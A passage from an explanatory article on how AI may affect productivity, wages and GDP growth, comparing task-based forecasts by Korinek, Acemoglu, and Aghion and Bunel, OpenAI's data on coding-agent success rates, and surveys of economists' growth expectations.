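Frey also cites weak productivity growth. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but by only 0.2% over the year on a measure that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. This gives his argument little support because AI was involved in only 1.4% of work, so national productivity would have changed little even if nobody had needed to check anything.

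His argument is therefore more useful for predicting where AI will pay off than how much it will pay off in total. It also identifies people who can check AI's work as a partner that firms could lose through neglect. Junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing the work themselves, so a firm that stops hiring them because AI can write first drafts may later have too few people who can check those drafts.

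### Robots and physical work

Korinek and colleagues divide American jobs into two groups. Management, professional, sales and office jobs, which they call cognitive occupations, employ 62% of workers. The other 38% work in jobs such as construction, nursing assistance and cooking. The model leaves out advances in robots, so AI can help only with the first group's tasks.

As AI does more cognitive work, physical work becomes the scarce input. In the most extreme scenario, AI takes part in nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in other occupations than they would have been without AI. The shortage of physical workers lasts because displaced office workers can't quickly become electricians.

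The limit that physical work places on output is far above the current level. Suppose AI did all cognitive work at no cost, everyone moved into the remaining occupations, and firms could get as much capital as they wanted at today's return. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output would rise to (1 ÷ 0.376)², or about seven times its level without AI, where 0.376 is the remaining occupations' share of the work. Raising output further would require better machines for physical work or more productive workers. AI could therefore bring very large gains even with a shortage of robots, although moving so many people into new occupations could take decades.

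Higher wages for physical work would also make it more profitable to invent robots that can do it. AI could help design the robots, but factories would still have to make them in large numbers, so some of the economists surveyed expect this partner technology to arrive slowly.

### Why AI may need fewer new partners

Electric motors needed power lines and often a new building, whereas AI can reach most office workers through computers and internet connections they already have. This helps explain why more than half of Americans were using generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after the launch of ChatGPT. Many may use it only occasionally, but easy access removes one of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electricity.

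AI may also do some of the co-invention it requires. When organisations replaced their mainframes, much of the work was rewriting software, and an AI agent that writes and tests software could make such a project cheaper.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an early indication of how far this has gone among the company's own researchers. EconoTimes reports the paper's estimates of how often coding agents completed a task without human help.

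| Research tasks given to agents | Period | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring the training of AI models for problems | August–October 2026 | 79% |
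| Writing code that runs models for users | August–October 2026 | 25% |

Agents' success rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not account for all of the increase. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude from their own tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

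Differences between types of task matter as much as the trend. If a project needs one task of each kind in the last two rows, and success in one doesn't affect the other, agents will complete both without help only about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). Better monitoring could raise that to 25% at most. People are therefore still needed, and they spend more and more of their time on the tasks that agents do badly.

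OpenAI's researchers value the agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports even faster recent growth for researchers as a whole. These figures measure use, which can also rise because people choose more expensive models. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best agents. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, a gain of at least 67% per person. But the researchers were guessing, and OpenAI did not test their guesses by taking the agents away.

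OpenAI is also unusually well suited to using AI because its researchers are experts in the technology, do nearly all their work on computers, and can often test results by running a program. A hospital has fewer of these advantages. An agent could write new software for ordering supplies, but the hospital would still have to decide whether to trust a supplier with its stockroom, and the staff would have to change how they work. AI reduces the technical work of co-invention, so these decisions and changes in habits make up a larger share of what remains.

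### Why forecasts differ so widely

Two influential papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula to forecast what AI would add to TFP:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those it is used for × saving per task × labour's share of income

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares its figures with those of Korinek and colleagues, who present three scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The two sets of figures use slightly different definitions. For example, Korinek and colleagues measure the saving per task in natural logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means that AI makes a task about 2.2 times as productive.

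| Assumption | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share it is used for | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

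Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's because several moderate differences in their assumptions multiply together. Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of tasks AI can affect is three times as high, the share of those tasks it is used for is about twice as high, and the saving is 1.5 times as large.

Korinek and colleagues also forecast GDP, which includes the effect of additional capital. In the modest scenario, the economy grows by 2.4% in 2030, compared with 2% without AI. It grows by 5.4% in the substantial scenario and 15.4% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32% above its path without AI. This is much more than the 13.4% gain in total factor productivity, mainly because firms own 56% more capital.

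The table changes one assumption of the extreme scenario at a time to show which matter most. It uses the model's equations for an economy without unemployment, which put output 43% above its path without AI. The published figure, which allows for the time displaced workers take to find new jobs, is 32%.

| Change to the extreme scenario | Output above the path without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
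| Elasticity between tasks is 0.3, not 0.5 | 42% |
| Saving per task is 0.30, not 0.80 | 31% |
| AI replaces people in 50% of its uses, not 90%, and one new task appears for every two automated | 24% |
| AI can affect 20% of tasks, not 50% | 14% |
| People use AI in 20% of those cases, not 60% | 12% |
| AI brings no additional capital | About 5% |

The supply of capital has the largest effect. Machines have to do the tasks that AI takes over from workers, so automation on this scale needs far more chips, buildings and power. If firms can't get them, the price of using machines rises until it is cheaper to give some tasks back to people. The model treats all capital alike, so it has no separate limit for electricity or chips. A forecast of 15% growth therefore depends on companies being able to add the necessary chips, buildings and power within a few years.

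How often firms use AI matters almost as much. Two firms with the same AI may use it in 20% or 60% of suitable cases, depending on how they have organised their work and how easily they can check the results. Much of what Frey and Castellacci describe enters the model through this rate of use, which Korinek and colleagues choose.

The elasticity between tasks makes little difference in these scenarios, but only because AI makes each task at most 2.2 times as productive. That improvement is too small for the tasks that improve least to limit output much. With much larger improvements, the limit would become important. Even if AI did its 30% of tasks at no cost, output would rise by at most about 91%, because people would still have to do the rest.

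AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* identifies another source of disagreement: whether AI can automate innovation. In Korinek and colleagues' model, this automation adds little by 2030. A richer economy spends more on research, but new ideas accumulate slowly and research still needs physical work, such as experiments. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI.

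The model omits the possibility that faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research again, so Korinek and colleagues regard their estimate as a likely lower bound. The rapid improvement in OpenAI's agents suggests that this omission could matter. But the agents' uneven success shows that speeding up some research tasks does not necessarily speed up the whole process by the same amount.

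Most forecasters expect far less than 15% growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the working paper based on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, compares forecasts from economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, expert forecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI and explained their low growth forecasts mainly by slow adoption.

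*Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a summary in Marginal Revolution, reports that survey respondents forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 even when asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. Disagreement about AI's future capabilities accounted for just 5.2% of the variance in forecasts, and the rest came from different views of how a given level of capability would affect the economy. The survey sorts capabilities into a few broad scenarios, so respondents may still disagree about capabilities within each one. Even so, they differ much less over what AI will be able to do than over how quickly firms, power supplies and workers will adjust to it.
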